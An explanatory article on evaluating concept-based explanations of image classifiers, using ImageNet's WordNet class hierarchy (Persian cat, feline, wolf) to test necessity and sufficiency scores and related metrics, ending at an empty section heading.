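# Testing concept-based explanations of image classifiers with hierarchical class labels

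## What is a concept-based explanation, and why check it against a class hierarchy?

A concept-based explanation states how much a property people can name, such as stripes, matters to a machine-learning model's prediction. Much of the research deals with image classifiers, programs that take a photograph and return one class, such as "zebra" or "Persian cat", from a fixed list. The methods produce scores that are hard to check because nobody knows beforehand what a given classifier relies on. Some researchers therefore use the class labels to work out what certain scores should be. Every Persian cat is a feline, so when the prediction is "Persian cat", a method that measures how necessary a concept is to a prediction should give "feline" a high score and "wolf" a low one. It is harder to tell whether a method that does so has found anything the classifier actually uses.

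### From photograph to prediction

A classifier receives a photograph as a long list of pixel values. A neural network processes that list in layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before it into a new list, and the numbers in the new list are that layer's activations. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, a review of the field, write the last step as a weighted sum. If a stands for the activations of the second-to-last layer, the network computes for each class k

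z_k = w_k · a + b_k

Here w_k is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b_k is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The result, z_k, is the logit of class k, a raw score that can be any number. A network with 1,000 classes produces 1,000 logits for each image and predicts the class with the highest one. A further formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, without changing their order.

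The prediction is the class with the highest logit, so the logit for "Persian cat" can drop a long way without changing the prediction, as long as no other class overtakes it. Explaining the logit is therefore different from explaining the predicted class, and a method can be right about one and wrong about the other. The activations also have no names. Training adjusts the weights until the correct class tends to have the highest logit, but it doesn't assign any activation to a particular concept, such as stripes.

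### Stripes, zebras and the trouble with checking

Older explanation methods score individual pixels. A heat map over a photograph of a zebra may highlight the animal's flank, but the viewer still has to guess whether the stripes, the outline or the grass behind it mattered. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed TCAV, a method that uses concepts instead. The user defines a concept such as "striped" by collecting example images, and in some of the paper's experiments 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. TCAV then expresses the influence of "striped" on the prediction "zebra" as a single number.

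Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024) state the same task more abstractly in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*. They look for a measure M(h, c, p) that returns one real number, the concept influence score. The function h is the model, and h(x) is +1 if the model predicts "zebra" for image x and −1 if it does not. The function c is the concept, and c(x) runs from −1 for no stripes to +1 for stripes. The value of c(x) depends only on the image, not on the model. Finally, p is the probability of encountering each image, so the score can change when the mix of images changes, even if the model and the concept stay the same.

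It is hard to check whether such a score is right. Kim and colleagues ran TCAV on two widely used networks and found that "red" mattered for fire engines, "striped" mattered for zebras, and "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". The apron result could mean that the network had learned a bias from its training photographs, or that the method had detected something else that the example pictures of women have in common. The fire engine result looks safer only because people expect fire engines to be red, but the network might recognise them by their ladders. So common sense can't establish whether a score is right about the network. Kim and colleagues discard scores that fail a test of statistical significance, which removes noise but doesn't show whether a stable score is about stripes or about something that usually accompanies stripes.

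### ImageNet and the tree behind its labels

Class labels offer a way around this difficulty because many of them already have a structure. WordNet, a database of English words, groups synonyms into sets that each stand for one meaning, and links narrower meanings to broader ones by the relation "is a". *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) used WordNet to organize a collection of images, and aimed to illustrate most of its roughly 80,000 noun meanings with 500 to 1,000 pictures each. One branch shown in the paper runs from mammal through placental, carnivore, canine, dog and working dog to husky. A structure like this, in which each narrower class (the subclass) lies inside a broader one (the superclass), is called a class hierarchy.

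Most classifiers in this literature were trained on a much smaller selection, the 1,000 classes of the annual ImageNet competition. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) explain in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* that they chose the classes so that none is an ancestor of another in the tree, and that each image has one label. The list includes "Persian cat" but not "feline", so a network trained on it has a logit for Persian cats and none for felines. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) also reports that the classifiers it examined did not use the hierarchy in training. For such a network, "feline" is like "striped", a property that people can name but that no output represents, except that people already know how "feline" relates to "Persian cat".

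The links for the Persian cat are easy to trace. ConceptNet's *en persian cat (n)*, an entry in an online database that carries over WordNet's relations, places it under the domestic cat. ConceptNet's *en feline (n, animal)* has cat as a type of feline and feline as a type of carnivore, which here means the zoological order and has nothing to do with diet. For the upper part, *A Novel Approach to Document Classification using WordNet* (2015) prints the chain above the dog, which shares it with the cat from carnivore upwards: placental, mammal, vertebrate, chordate, animal. With the intermediate steps left out, the sets nest like this:

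Persian cat ⊂ feline ⊂ carnivore ⊂ mammal ⊂ animal

Calling the hierarchy a tree is a slight simplification. *Dynamic semantic networks for exploration of creative thinking* (2025) describes WordNet as a rooted directed acyclic graph, so its links never form a loop, but a meaning can have several parents. ConceptNet's *en domestic cat (n)*, for example, lists two parents for the domestic cat, cat and domestic animal. Each parent class still contains everything in the child class, but two classes can overlap without either containing the other, as felines and domestic animals do. Anyone who wants two classes with no members in common therefore has to check that they don't overlap.

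Superclass labels are practical because they can be looked up for the entire training set of about 1.28 million images, whereas a concept such as "striped" requires people to collect or label pictures. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) uses this approach with 55 broad WordNet meanings, such as plant, tool and vehicle. It labels every image with each of the 55 that its class descends from.

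### Necessary and sufficient, read off the sets

If a target class T lies inside a concept C, then every member of T is also a member of C. This makes C necessary for T, because nothing can be in T without being in C. It also makes T sufficient for C, because being in T guarantees being in C. The testbed, a dataset and task for which the right answer is known before the explanation method runs, consists of pairs of labels for which this inclusion either holds or plainly fails.

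ImageNet's validation set has 50 images for each of its 1,000 classes. Feng and colleagues count 13 of those classes as felines, so the set has 650 feline images, 50 of which are Persian cats.

| Target class T | Concept C | Images of T that fall under C | Images of C that fall under T | By the labels, C is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | feline | 50 of 50 | 50 of 650 | necessary for T, not sufficient |
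| feline | Persian cat | 50 of 650 | 50 of 50 | sufficient for T, not necessary |
| Persian cat | wolf | none | none | neither |
| feline | wolf | none | none | neither |

A necessity score should be high in the first row and low in the second, and a sufficiency score should be low in the first and high in the second. The gap is wide, since 50 of 650 is about 8%. A method that gives a single "importance" score can't be judged on these rows until its makers say whether the score is meant to measure necessity or sufficiency.

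### Labels, predictions and causes

The table shows only relations among labels, which don't depend on any trained network and are partly a matter of convention. For example, *Are "Hierarchical" Visual Representations Hierarchical?* (Shen, Farhadi and Kusupati, 2023) introduces 12 small hierarchical datasets built from ImageNet. In one of them, the superclass "wolf" consists of the red wolf and the coyote, a grouping that many zoologists would not accept.

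The labels on individual photographs can also be wrong or incomplete. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, found that the class "tiger cat", meant for striped domestic cats, contains many tigers. Based on another model's predictions, they estimate that tigers make up nearly a quarter of its training images. This error matters when testing the concept "domestic cat", but not "feline", since tigers are felines too. They also estimate that 15 to 21% of validation images show objects from several ImageNet classes. A photograph labelled "sofa" may show a cat on the sofa, but the look-up will still record the concept "feline" as absent.

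Finding a relation among predictions requires running the network, because the class hierarchy alone only gives relations among labels. Suppose a network predicts "Persian cat" for 52 validation images, of which 49 have a feline label and three show long-haired dogs. Then 94% of the images predicted as Persian cats are felines. This figure depends on how often the network confuses cats with other things. A perfect classifier would reproduce the relation among labels exactly, whatever it had learned to look for in the images.

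Causal dependence concerns how the output would change if a feature of the image changed and the rest stayed the same. An example from Yeh and colleagues shows how it differs from the other two. In the example, a dataset has equal numbers of cats and dogs, 90% of the cats are white, 90% of the dogs are black, and the model responds only to colour. Because 90% of the white animals are cats, a method that measures association will rate the concept "cat" highly for the output "white". But replacing a white cat with a white dog leaves the output unchanged, while painting the cat black reverses it. Only such a deliberate change, called an intervention, reveals that the model depends on colour and not on species.

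An experimenter can at least say what it would mean to intervene on stripes or fur colour, for example by editing a picture to turn a white cat black. It is much less clear what it would mean to intervene on a superclass. A Persian cat that is not a feline is a contradiction in terms, so the experimenter would have to change a visible stand-in, such as the ears or the muzzle. The words "necessary" and "sufficient" can be confusing here because people use them both for inclusion between sets and for causes. "Feline" is necessary for "Persian cat" in the table's sense, but this doesn't show whether removing feline features from a picture would stop the classifier from predicting "Persian cat".

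### What a testbed needs

A single pair of labels is a poor test, because a program that gave every concept the maximum score would correctly rate "feline" as necessary for "Persian cat". The testbed therefore needs a known negative as well as a known positive. In Feng and colleagues' experiment on cats and wolves, "wolf" is the negative. It makes a harder test than "sailboat" would, because wolves and cats are both furry, four-legged carnivores, so it can reveal whether a method is responding to fur in general.

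The table includes both directions, so any method that only measures how similar "feline" and "Persian cat" are must fail one of the first two rows. It returns the same number whichever of the two is the target.

Some bad methods can still pass the test. A program that ignored the network and looked up the answers in WordNet would get every row right. To catch it, the tester needs networks that have the same labels but different correct answers. Kim and colleagues did something similar. They printed captions onto photographs and trained four networks on versions with more or less reliable captions, so that a network could learn to use the picture, the words or both. They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to see which it had used, though they call this only an approximated ground truth. A test based on the class tree uses the same correct answers for every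 network, whether the network recognises cats by their faces or by the cushions they lie on.

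## How does the cat-and-wolf test score necessity and sufficiency?

Feng and colleagues published the cat-and-wolf test in January 2024 to check their own scores for necessity and sufficiency. The necessity score is the average concept value among the images that the model assigns to the class. The sufficiency score is the average prediction among the images that show the concept. On a standard network, both scores were high and low where the class hierarchy implies they should be. How demanding the test is depends on where these averages come from and on what a perfect classifier would score.

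### From three axioms to a weighted sum

The measure M(h, c, p) from the previous section depends on the predictions h, the concept values c and the image probabilities p. To find a formula for M, Feng and colleagues first state three conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable measure should satisfy, and then work out which formulas satisfy all three.

The first axiom is linearity. It requires M to be a sum with one term per image, in which each term depends only on that image's own prediction, concept value and probability:

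M(h, c, p) = Σ m(h(x), c(x), p(x))

A photograph of a zebra therefore contributes the same amount whatever the other photographs show, as long as its own three numbers stay the same.

The second axiom, recursivity, deals with duplicates. Suppose a photograph has probability 0.2, and someone replaces it with two identical copies that have probability 0.1 each. The model gives both copies the same prediction and both show the same concept, so M should not change. For the individual terms this means

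m(h, c, p₁ + p₂) = m(h, c, p₁) + m(h, c, p₂)

In information theory, the same name refers to a different rule. *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures* (Csiszár, 2008) states that when one outcome splits into two, entropy, a measure of uncertainty, grows by the probability of that outcome times the uncertainty of the split. For example, splitting an outcome of probability 0.2 into equal halves adds 0.2 bits. There is no reason for an influence score to grow this way, because two copies of a zebra contain no more evidence about stripes than one.

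The weighted sum follows in a few steps. Adding p to itself a times gives m(h, c, ap) = a · m(h, c, p) for any whole number a. The same rule applied to p/a gives m(h, c, p/a) = m(h, c, p)/a. Together these make each term proportional to p for every fraction. If s(h, c) stands for the constant of proportionality, the measure becomes

M(h, c, p) = Σ p(x) · s(h(x), c(x))

The proof covers only probabilities that are ratios of whole numbers. This is enough in practice, because each image in a set of N has probability 1/N. M is then the average of s over the set.

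Linearity and recursivity do not restrict s. The third axiom, similarity, requires s to express how well the prediction and the concept value agree, which more than one function can do. The simplest is the product h · c, which is +1 when prediction and concept are both present or both absent, and −1 when only one is present. Another is 1 − (h − c)²/2, which also runs from +1 for full agreement to −1 for full disagreement. The two differ for intermediate concept values. If the model predicts "zebra" for an animal with faint stripes and c(x) = 0, the product gives 0 and the squared version gives 0.5. They always give the same value for yes-or-no labels such as "feline", so the choice does not affect the cat-and-wolf test. Feng and colleagues suggest further research into what different similarity functions mean.

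The axioms therefore justify averaging but do much less to determine what to average. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, gave axioms for entropy, but according to Csiszár's survey he thought they only lent the definition "a certain plausibility" and that its real justification was its usefulness. The same standard seems right for influence scores, which is a reason to test them on cases with known answers.

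### Three measures from one formula

When the similarity function is the product, the weighted sum becomes the symmetric measure, E[h(x) · c(x)], where E is the average over images drawn according to p. Exchanging h and c doesn't change its value, which is why it is called symmetric and why it can't distinguish necessity from sufficiency.

The other two measures come from applying the same formula to a selection of the images:

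- Class-conditioned measure: E[c(x) | h(x) = 1]. The vertical bar means "among the images for which". Only images that the model assigns to the class count, and since h is 1 for all of them, the product h · c reduces to c.
- Concept-conditioned measure: E[h(x) | c(x) ≥ θ]. Only images whose concept value reaches a threshold θ count. For a yes-or-no concept, these are the images with c(x) = 1, and the product reduces to h.

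Selecting images changes the distribution p, so the two conditioned measures satisfy the axioms with respect to the selected images. They are not strictly linear in the original p, because each is a weighted sum divided by the total probability of the selected images.

For yes-or-no values, each conditioned measure is a percentage rescaled to run from −1 (0%) to +1 (100%). If a share q of the selected images has the value +1, the average is 2q − 1, so 50% becomes 0. The imaginary network from the previous section predicted "Persian cat" for 49 felines and three long-haired dogs, so its class-conditioned score for "feline" is (49 − 3)/52, or about 0.88.

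These averages apply the set-based senses of "necessary" and "sufficient" to predictions instead of labels. A class-conditioned score of +1 means that every image in the set that got the prediction showed the concept, and a concept-conditioned score of +1 means that every image that showed the concept got the prediction. Feng and colleagues compute both scores from the collected images, without changing the concept in any of them. The causal reading of the two terms, which *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) describes, requires interventions. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) bases its scores on that reading, defining them as the probability that the decision would have been different had the concept taken another value.

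### Computing the scores

The averages are easy to compute because the user doesn't have to change anything. For the class-conditioned measure, the user runs the model on a collection of images, keeps those it assigns to the class, labels them for the concept and takes the mean label. For the concept-conditioned measure, the user gathers images that show the concept, runs the model on them and takes the mean prediction. Neither calculation needs the model's activations or weights, so the method works for any model, including ones that are not neural networks.

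Feng and colleagues' proofs use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. In its standard two-sided form, the average of values between −1 and +1 over n independent images lies within √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.38 for 50 images and about 0.11 for 650. Getting within 0.1 takes about 740 images. These are worst-case margins, and the actual error is much smaller when nearly all the images have the same value. Fifty images, the number of Persian cats in ImageNet's validation set, are enough to tell a score near +1 from one near −1, but not to compare two networks that score 0.7 and 0.8.

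Labelling the concepts takes the most work. Feng and colleagues tried to automate it with BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about pictures, by asking it 11 differently worded yes-or-no questions for each of 64 concepts. When they recorded a concept as present after more than one "yes", BLIP-2 found 95% of the concepts that human labellers had marked, but only 51% of its labels were right overall. With a threshold of more than five, 81% of its labels were right and it found 77% of the marked concepts. Errors of that size distort the scores. If a concept were present in every image of a class and BLIP-2 missed it in 23% of them, the class-conditioned score would be about 0.53 instead of 1. Labels taken from a class hierarchy avoid this problem, except for photographs that are mislabelled in ImageNet itself.

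### Thirteen cats and a wolf

The test uses ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier already trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Classes 281 to 293 are the felines (family Felidae), and their names are listed in Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*. Five are domestic cats (tabby, tiger cat, Persian, Siamese and Egyptian) and eight are wild (cougar, lynx, leopard, snow leopard, jaguar, lion, tiger and cheetah). Names alone would have been a poor guide to which classes are felines, because class 383, "Madagascar cat", is a lemur and "bear cat" is a listed name for the red panda.

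The test has two scenarios. In the first, the predictor h predicts one narrow class, such as "Persian cat" or "cheetah", and the concept is either "feline" or "wolf". Feng and colleagues compute the class-conditioned measure, which should be high for "feline" and low for "wolf".

The second scenario reverses the roles, so the concept is a narrow class such as "Persian cat" and the predictor h predicts a broad one. Feng and colleagues compute the concept-conditioned measure, which should be high when h predicts "feline". As a control, they change h to predict "wolf", and the score should then be low.

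ResNet-18 has no "feline" output, so Feng and colleagues build a predictor by pooling the 13 narrow cat classes. They set h(x) = 1 whenever the network's top class is numbered from 281 to 293. They say they chose this rule for simplicity, and another rule could give different answers. Suppose the network gives an image a 30% probability of "Siberian husky" and 5% for each of the 13 cat classes. The pooled predictor returns "not feline" because the husky is the top class, even though the cat classes total 65%.

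Pooling also makes the task easier for the network. The pretrained ResNet-18 from the PyTorch software library ranks the correct class first for only 69.8% of ImageNet's validation images, and in its top five for 89.1%. Some of its errors will be confusions between similar cats, and the pooled predictor does not count these as errors. Suppose the network labels 38 of the 50 Persian cats correctly, mistakes ten for other cats and two for dogs. It then scores (38 − 12)/50 = 0.52 as a predictor of "Persian cat" but (48 − 2)/50 = 0.92 as a predictor of "feline". The second scenario can therefore produce a high score even for a network that often gets the breed wrong.

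Feng and colleagues report that ResNet-18 behaved as expected in both scenarios. They chart the scores without printing the values, so the published result is only that the scores were higher for the pairing that the hierarchy supports and lower for the wolf.

### What a perfect classifier would score

The ideal values are easy to work out, and they give the directions some scale. Assume a classifier that labels all 50,000 validation images correctly. Three ImageNet classes have "wolf" as their main name, the timber wolf, the white wolf and the red wolf, so let "wolf" cover those 150 images. For the pairing of the predictor "Persian cat" with the concept "feline", all 50 predicted images are felines and the class-conditioned measure is +1. In the other direction, 50 of the 650 felines get the prediction "Persian cat" and 600 don't, so the concept-conditioned measure is

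(50 − 600)/650 = −11/13 ≈ −0.85

| Predictor h | Concept c | Class-conditioned (necessity) | Concept-conditioned (sufficiency) | Symmetric, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | feline | +1 | −0.85 | 0.976 |
| Persian cat | wolf | −1 | −1 | 0.992 |
| feline | Persian cat | −0.85 | +1 | 0.976 |
| wolf | Persian cat | −1 | −1 | 0.992 |

The last column shows why this kind of test needs the conditioned measures. For a perfect classifier, the symmetric measure rates "wolf" as more important to "Persian cat" than "feline" is. It counts agreements minus disagreements, and nearly all the agreements are images that show neither animal. "Persian cat" and "feline" disagree on the 600 images of felines that aren't Persian cats, while "Persian cat" and "wolf" disagree on only the 200 images of Persian cats and wolves. Even when only the 800 images of cats and wolves are counted, the symmetric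 score is −0.5 for "feline" and +0.5 for "wolf".

In the table, the value −0.85 depends on how many images each class has, unlike the conditioned measures' values of +1 and −1. If Persian cats made up half of all the felines, "feline" would score 0 as a sufficient concept for "Persian cat", even with the same classifier and hierarchy. Anyone comparing sufficiency scores from two datasets therefore has to check the mix of classes first.

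The table also shows that the direction of a result is weak evidence without the size. If a researcher mistakenly used the class-conditioned measure in the second scenario instead of the concept-conditioned one, a perfect classifier would score −0.85 with "feline" as the predictor and −1 with "wolf". The direction would still be right, and only the size of the scores would reveal the mistake. The two scenarios that Feng and colleagues describe leave out the pairings that separate necessity from sufficiency, which are the two that score −0.85 in the table.

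The scores also depend on which images are tested. A network that guessed at random would assign "Persian cat" to a random sample of the images, so its class-conditioned score for any concept would reflect only how common the concept is. On the full validation set, it would score low for both concepts, about −0.97 for "feline" and −0.99 for "wolf". On a set of only cats and wolves, it would score +0.63 for "feline" and −0.63 for "wolf", which looks like a pass. Researchers who report these scores should therefore also report how often the concept occurs in the whole set. Even when a competent network passes, it may not be using the concept.

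### What the scores are for

Feng and colleagues intend the measures for comparing and repairing models, and they prove how the measures relate to older methods such as TCAV. Their main applications use a-Pascal, a dataset of 6,340 training and 6,355 test images in 20 classes, each labelled by people for 64 concepts such as "wing" and "shiny". This dataset has no hierarchy to supply the right answers, so they compute the same averages with the true class in place of the model's prediction and use the result as a reference. If 40% of the pictures labelled "cat" show a tail, but 60% of those that a model classifies as "cat" do, the model's "cat" predictions are skewed towards pictures with tails.

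One comparison was between two simple models: a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and a random forest, which takes a vote among 100 decision trees. Both were 87% accurate. For "cat", the forest scored "tail", "torso" and "leg" higher than the regression did, and "eye" lower. For "chair", the forest scored "leather" higher than the regression did, and higher than the labels supported. Feng and colleagues suggest that such differences can help a user choose between equally accurate models, since a high score for an irrelevant concept may be a sign that the model relies on a coincidence in its training data.

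Feng and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion from comparing ResNet-18 networks trained with SGD and AdamW. The AdamW network was slightly more accurate, at 60.3% against 58.5%. But the pictures it classified as motorbikes contained the concept "leg" too often and "engine" too rarely compared with the labels, so they judge SGD more suitable for the task. The score doesn't justify that conclusion, because a motorbike picture with a leg in it probably has a rider, and a model can pick more pictures with riders for reasons unrelated to legs, such as the angle of the photograph.

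The third application uses the scores to adjust CLIP, a model that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers, or embeddings. CLIP classifies a picture by finding the text, such as "a photo of a bottle", whose embedding matches it best. Feng and colleagues found ten classes whose predictions were too often associated with 13 concepts, most of them parts of the body. For example, many pictures that CLIP classified as "bottle" showed heads, ears and torsos, which presumably belonged to people near the bottles. Feng and colleagues subtracted 0.1 times each unwanted concept's embedding from the embedding of the class text, having chosen the factor by trial and error on the training data. The F1 score, which combines the share of a class's images that a model finds with the share of its predictions that are right, rose from 0.6796 to 0.7042.

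The gain is modest, and not every version of the method improved accuracy. When Feng and colleagues learned the factor from labelled examples instead, using one example per class raised F1 to 0.7001 but lowered accuracy from 78.2% to 76.4%. With 16 examples per class, accuracy was 78.4%. The ten edited classes also include "bird" and "horse", for which heads and eyes are relevant, so the edits are better understood as correcting how often a concept accompanies a prediction than as removing irrelevant concepts.

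## Does a passed test show that the classifier uses the concept?

A pass shows that a network's predictions agree with the labels, but not how the network made those predictions. When the concept is itself a class label, as in the cat-and-wolf test, both conditioned measures become ordinary measures of accuracy. An accurate network therefore passes regardless of what it responds to in the picture.

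### With class labels, both scores measure accuracy

Suppose a network predicts "Persian cat" for 100 images, and 97 of them show felines. The class-conditioned measure for "feline" is then 2 × 0.97 − 1 = 0.94. If each "Persian cat" prediction counts as a guess that the image shows a feline, 97% is the network's precision, the share of its positive answers that are right. The concept-conditioned measure relates in the same way to recall, the share of relevant cases that a classifier finds. In the earlier example, the pooled predictor had a recall of 96% on Persian cats, which gave its score of 2 × 0.96 − 1 = 0.92.

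A network doesn't have to be very accurate to pass. Let p be the share of its "Persian cat" predictions that are correct. The images it gets right all show a feline and not a wolf, so "feline" scores at least 2p − 1 and "wolf" at most 1 − 2p. Whenever p is above one half, "feline" must score higher. At p = 0.7, for example, "feline" gets at least 0.4 and "wolf" at most −0.4, and the gap grows if most of the errors are other cats. A similar argument applies to the concept-conditioned measure. A network that classifies more than half of the Persian cats as some kind of feline can't also classify more than half as some kind of wolf, because each image has only one top class.

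These bounds are arithmetic and hold for any classifier, provided the labels are right. They also undermine one aim of the measures. Feng and colleagues argue that a measure of influence should not depend on the true answers. In their example, who later repaid a loan doesn't matter when measuring how an applicant's profession affects a model's lending decision. But an accurate classifier's predictions are nearly the same as the true classes, so replacing one with the other hardly changes the score. For a perfect classifier, anyone could calculate the score from the labels without running the network. Only the network's mistakes can move the score away from that value, and for "feline" only mistakes that involve something other than a cat.

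### Two networks with the same predictions

In a hypothetical collection of photographs, 97 show a Persian cat on a velvet cushion and three show a Pekinese dog on one. All 100 animals have long coats and flat faces, and no other picture in the collection shows a cushion or an animal with those features. One network predicts "Persian cat" when it detects the flat face and long coat, and another does so when it detects a cushion. Both predict "Persian cat" for the same 100 images, so both score 0.94 for "feline" and −1 for "wolf".

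This follows from the definition, because a network enters the measures only through its predictions. If two networks A and B satisfy h_A(x) = h_B(x) for every image in the collection, then

M(h_A, c, p) = M(h_B, c, p)

for every concept c. Choosing a better concept doesn't help, because "cushion" scores +1 for both networks although one of them ignores cushions. A larger collection doesn't help either, as long as the animals and the cushions always appear together. The two networks come apart only on a new kind of picture, such as a Persian cat on a lawn.

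Feng and colleagues mention a principle from research on scoring input features that requires identical attributions for functionally equivalent models, meaning models that give the same output for every possible input. The principle doesn't apply to the two networks here, because they agree only on the collected images and not on the cat on the lawn. A defender of the measures therefore can't use it to argue that the networks ought to get equal explanations.

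*Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) provides a simple case of this kind with real networks. Each image contained one coloured bar, and the network had to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones. In one dataset, red and green were equally common in both classes. In the other, 90% of the vertical bars were green and 90% of the horizontal bars were red. Goyal and colleagues recoloured the bars and found that the networks ignored colour in both cases. They did not compute the class-conditioned measure, but its value is easy to derive for a network that classifies every bar correctly. For the class "vertical", the concept "green" would score 0 on the balanced dataset and 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8 on the other, even though colour had no effect in either case.

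### Broad concepts win on necessity, narrow ones on sufficiency

The class-conditioned measure has another weakness when the concepts come from a hierarchy. Widening a concept never removes images from it, so the share of images assigned to a class that show the concept can only rise or stay the same. Suppose a network calls 100 images "Persian cat", and 90 of them show Persian cats, seven show other cats, and three show a dog, a guinea pig and a teddy bear. The share is then 90% for the concept "Persian cat", 97% for "cat" and 99% for "animal".

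| Concept | Predicted images that show it | Class-conditioned score |
|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 90 of 100 | 0.80 |
| feline | 97 of 100 | 0.94 |
| carnivore | 98 of 100 | 0.96 |
| mammal | 99 of 100 | 0.98 |
| animal | 99 of 100 | 0.98 |
| entity | 100 of 100 | 1.00 |

"Entity" is the top of WordNet's noun hierarchy, so it scores +1 for every class of every network. This is correct as a statement about necessity, because nothing can be a Persian cat without being an entity, but it explains nothing. A user who picks the concept with the highest score will end up at the top of the hierarchy, and nothing in the scores shows that "feline" is the level worth reporting.

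The concept-conditioned measure favours narrow concepts when the predicted class stays the same. A concept's score is the average of its subclasses' scores, weighted by number of images, so some subclass must score at least as high as the whole concept. Suppose the pooled predictor finds 630 of the 650 felines, including all 50 cheetahs, and misses the other 20. Then "cheetah" scores 1.00 as a sufficient concept for the prediction "feline", while "feline" itself scores only (630 − 20)/650 ≈ 0.94. A concept that fits only a single correctly classified photograph would also score 1.00.

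The symmetric measure uses every image, but it still ranks "wolf" above "feline" for a perfect classifier, as the earlier table showed. With one wolf class, such as the timber wolf, instead of three, "wolf" scores 0.996 and "feline" 0.976. "Unicorn", which no image shows, would score even higher, at 0.998.

### What happens when the labels change

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, developed tests for these weaknesses. They studied the short descriptions, such as "pets", that researchers attach to single units of a network, where a unit can be a neuron, a direction in activation space or the output for a class. They showed that the evaluation methods of 19 earlier studies, from surveys of human raters to automatic scoring by language models, all compare a list of how strongly the unit responds to each input with a list of whether each input shows the concept.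 They then compared 18 ways of turning the two lists into a score.

Both conditioned measures are among the 18, on a scale from 0 to 1, but their names there are easy to mix up. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the concept as a guess about whether the unit is active. This swaps precision and recall, so their "recall" is the class-conditioned measure and their "precision" is the concept-conditioned one. They call the choice arbitrary and note that it has led to conflicting definitions in the literature. Their "accuracy" is the share of inputs on which the two lists agree, and the symmetric measure equals twice that share minus one.

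They illustrate the problem with six pictures and a unit that is active for a dog, a cat and another dog, but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The correct description of the unit is "pet". The last column of the table gives the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of images where the unit is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

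| Description | Class-conditioned | Concept-conditioned | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the IoU identifies "pet" as the correct description. The class-conditioned measure doesn't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the concept-conditioned measure doesn't distinguish it from "dog" or "cat".

The two tests generalise this example without needing any related concepts. In the Missing Labels Test, Oikarinen and colleagues start from a unit's correct concept and delete about half of its positive labels at random, which imitates a description that is too narrow. In the Extra Labels Test, they add positive labels to random inputs until the concept covers about twice as many inputs, which imitates a description that is too broad. A reliable metric should give the damaged labels a lower score. To pass,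 a metric's score had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units, both in real networks and in simulations of ideal units. The table shows the average results for the real units, which came from six settings with images and two with text.

| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Class-conditioned ("recall") | 98.66% | 0.00% |
| Concept-conditioned ("precision") | 45.73% | 99.81% |
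| Accuracy | 23.79% | 70.37% |
| F1 score | 93.68% | 99.82% |
| IoU | 93.62% | 99.81% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.61% | 99.46% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.45% | 99.26% |
| Correlation | 99.41% | 99.92% |

Only the last five of the 18 metrics passed. The class-conditioned measure gets a zero for the same reason as in the table of broader concepts. Extra labels can't turn a feline into a non-feline, so the score never falls. The concept-conditioned measure fails because random deletion removes hits and misses in equal proportion, so its expected value stays the same and the measured score rises or falls by chance. Accuracy fails because most concepts are rare. If a concept covers one image in 1,000 and matches the unit perfectly, deleting half of its labels lowers the accuracy by only 0.0005.

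Random labels only roughly approximate those of broader and narrower classes, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests with WordNet. For each of the 1,000 class outputs of an ImageNet network, they replaced the class's labels with those of its smallest superclass. The class-conditioned score never fell, while the IoU fell in 99.79% of cases. They also built 400 superclass outputs and replaced each superclass's labels with those of its largest subclass. The concept-conditioned score fell in only 43.68% of these cases, compared with 91.58% for the IoU.

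Another of their experiments shows how much the results depend on the choice of concepts. They scored every pairing of a class output with a concept and measured how well each metric ranked the correct pairings above the wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. The class-conditioned measure reached 0.9989 with only the 1,000 ImageNet classes but dropped to 0.0832 when they added the superclasses. The concept-conditioned measure dropped from 0.9989 to 0.8592, and correlation, the best metric, from 0.9998 to 0.9399. The class-conditioned measure therefore works almost perfectly when the classes don't overlap, and it can handle "Persian cat", "feline" and "wolf" as long as "feline" is compared only with "wolf". It fails when "feline" has to be compared with "mammal", which the cat-and-wolf test doesn't do.

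A necessity score should not have to pass the Extra Labels Test. "Animal" is necessary for "Persian cat", so a necessity score that marked it down would be wrong. Oikarinen and colleagues want a description that fits all the cases in which a unit is active and no others, which requires both necessity and sufficiency. It is therefore better to report the two conditioned measures side by side or to use a metric that combines them. Correlation also corrects the ranking that the symmetric measure got wrong. For the perfect classifier on 1,000 balanced classes, the prediction "Persian cat" has a correlation of about 0.28 with "feline" and −0.001 with "timber wolf".

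Even the five metrics that passed can't distinguish the shape network from the cushion network, because they too compare only a network's responses with the concept labels. Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing their tests doesn't guarantee that a metric is good. Their framework also covers only how inputs activate a unit, not how changing the unit's activation would alter the network's output.

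### Necessary and sufficient causes

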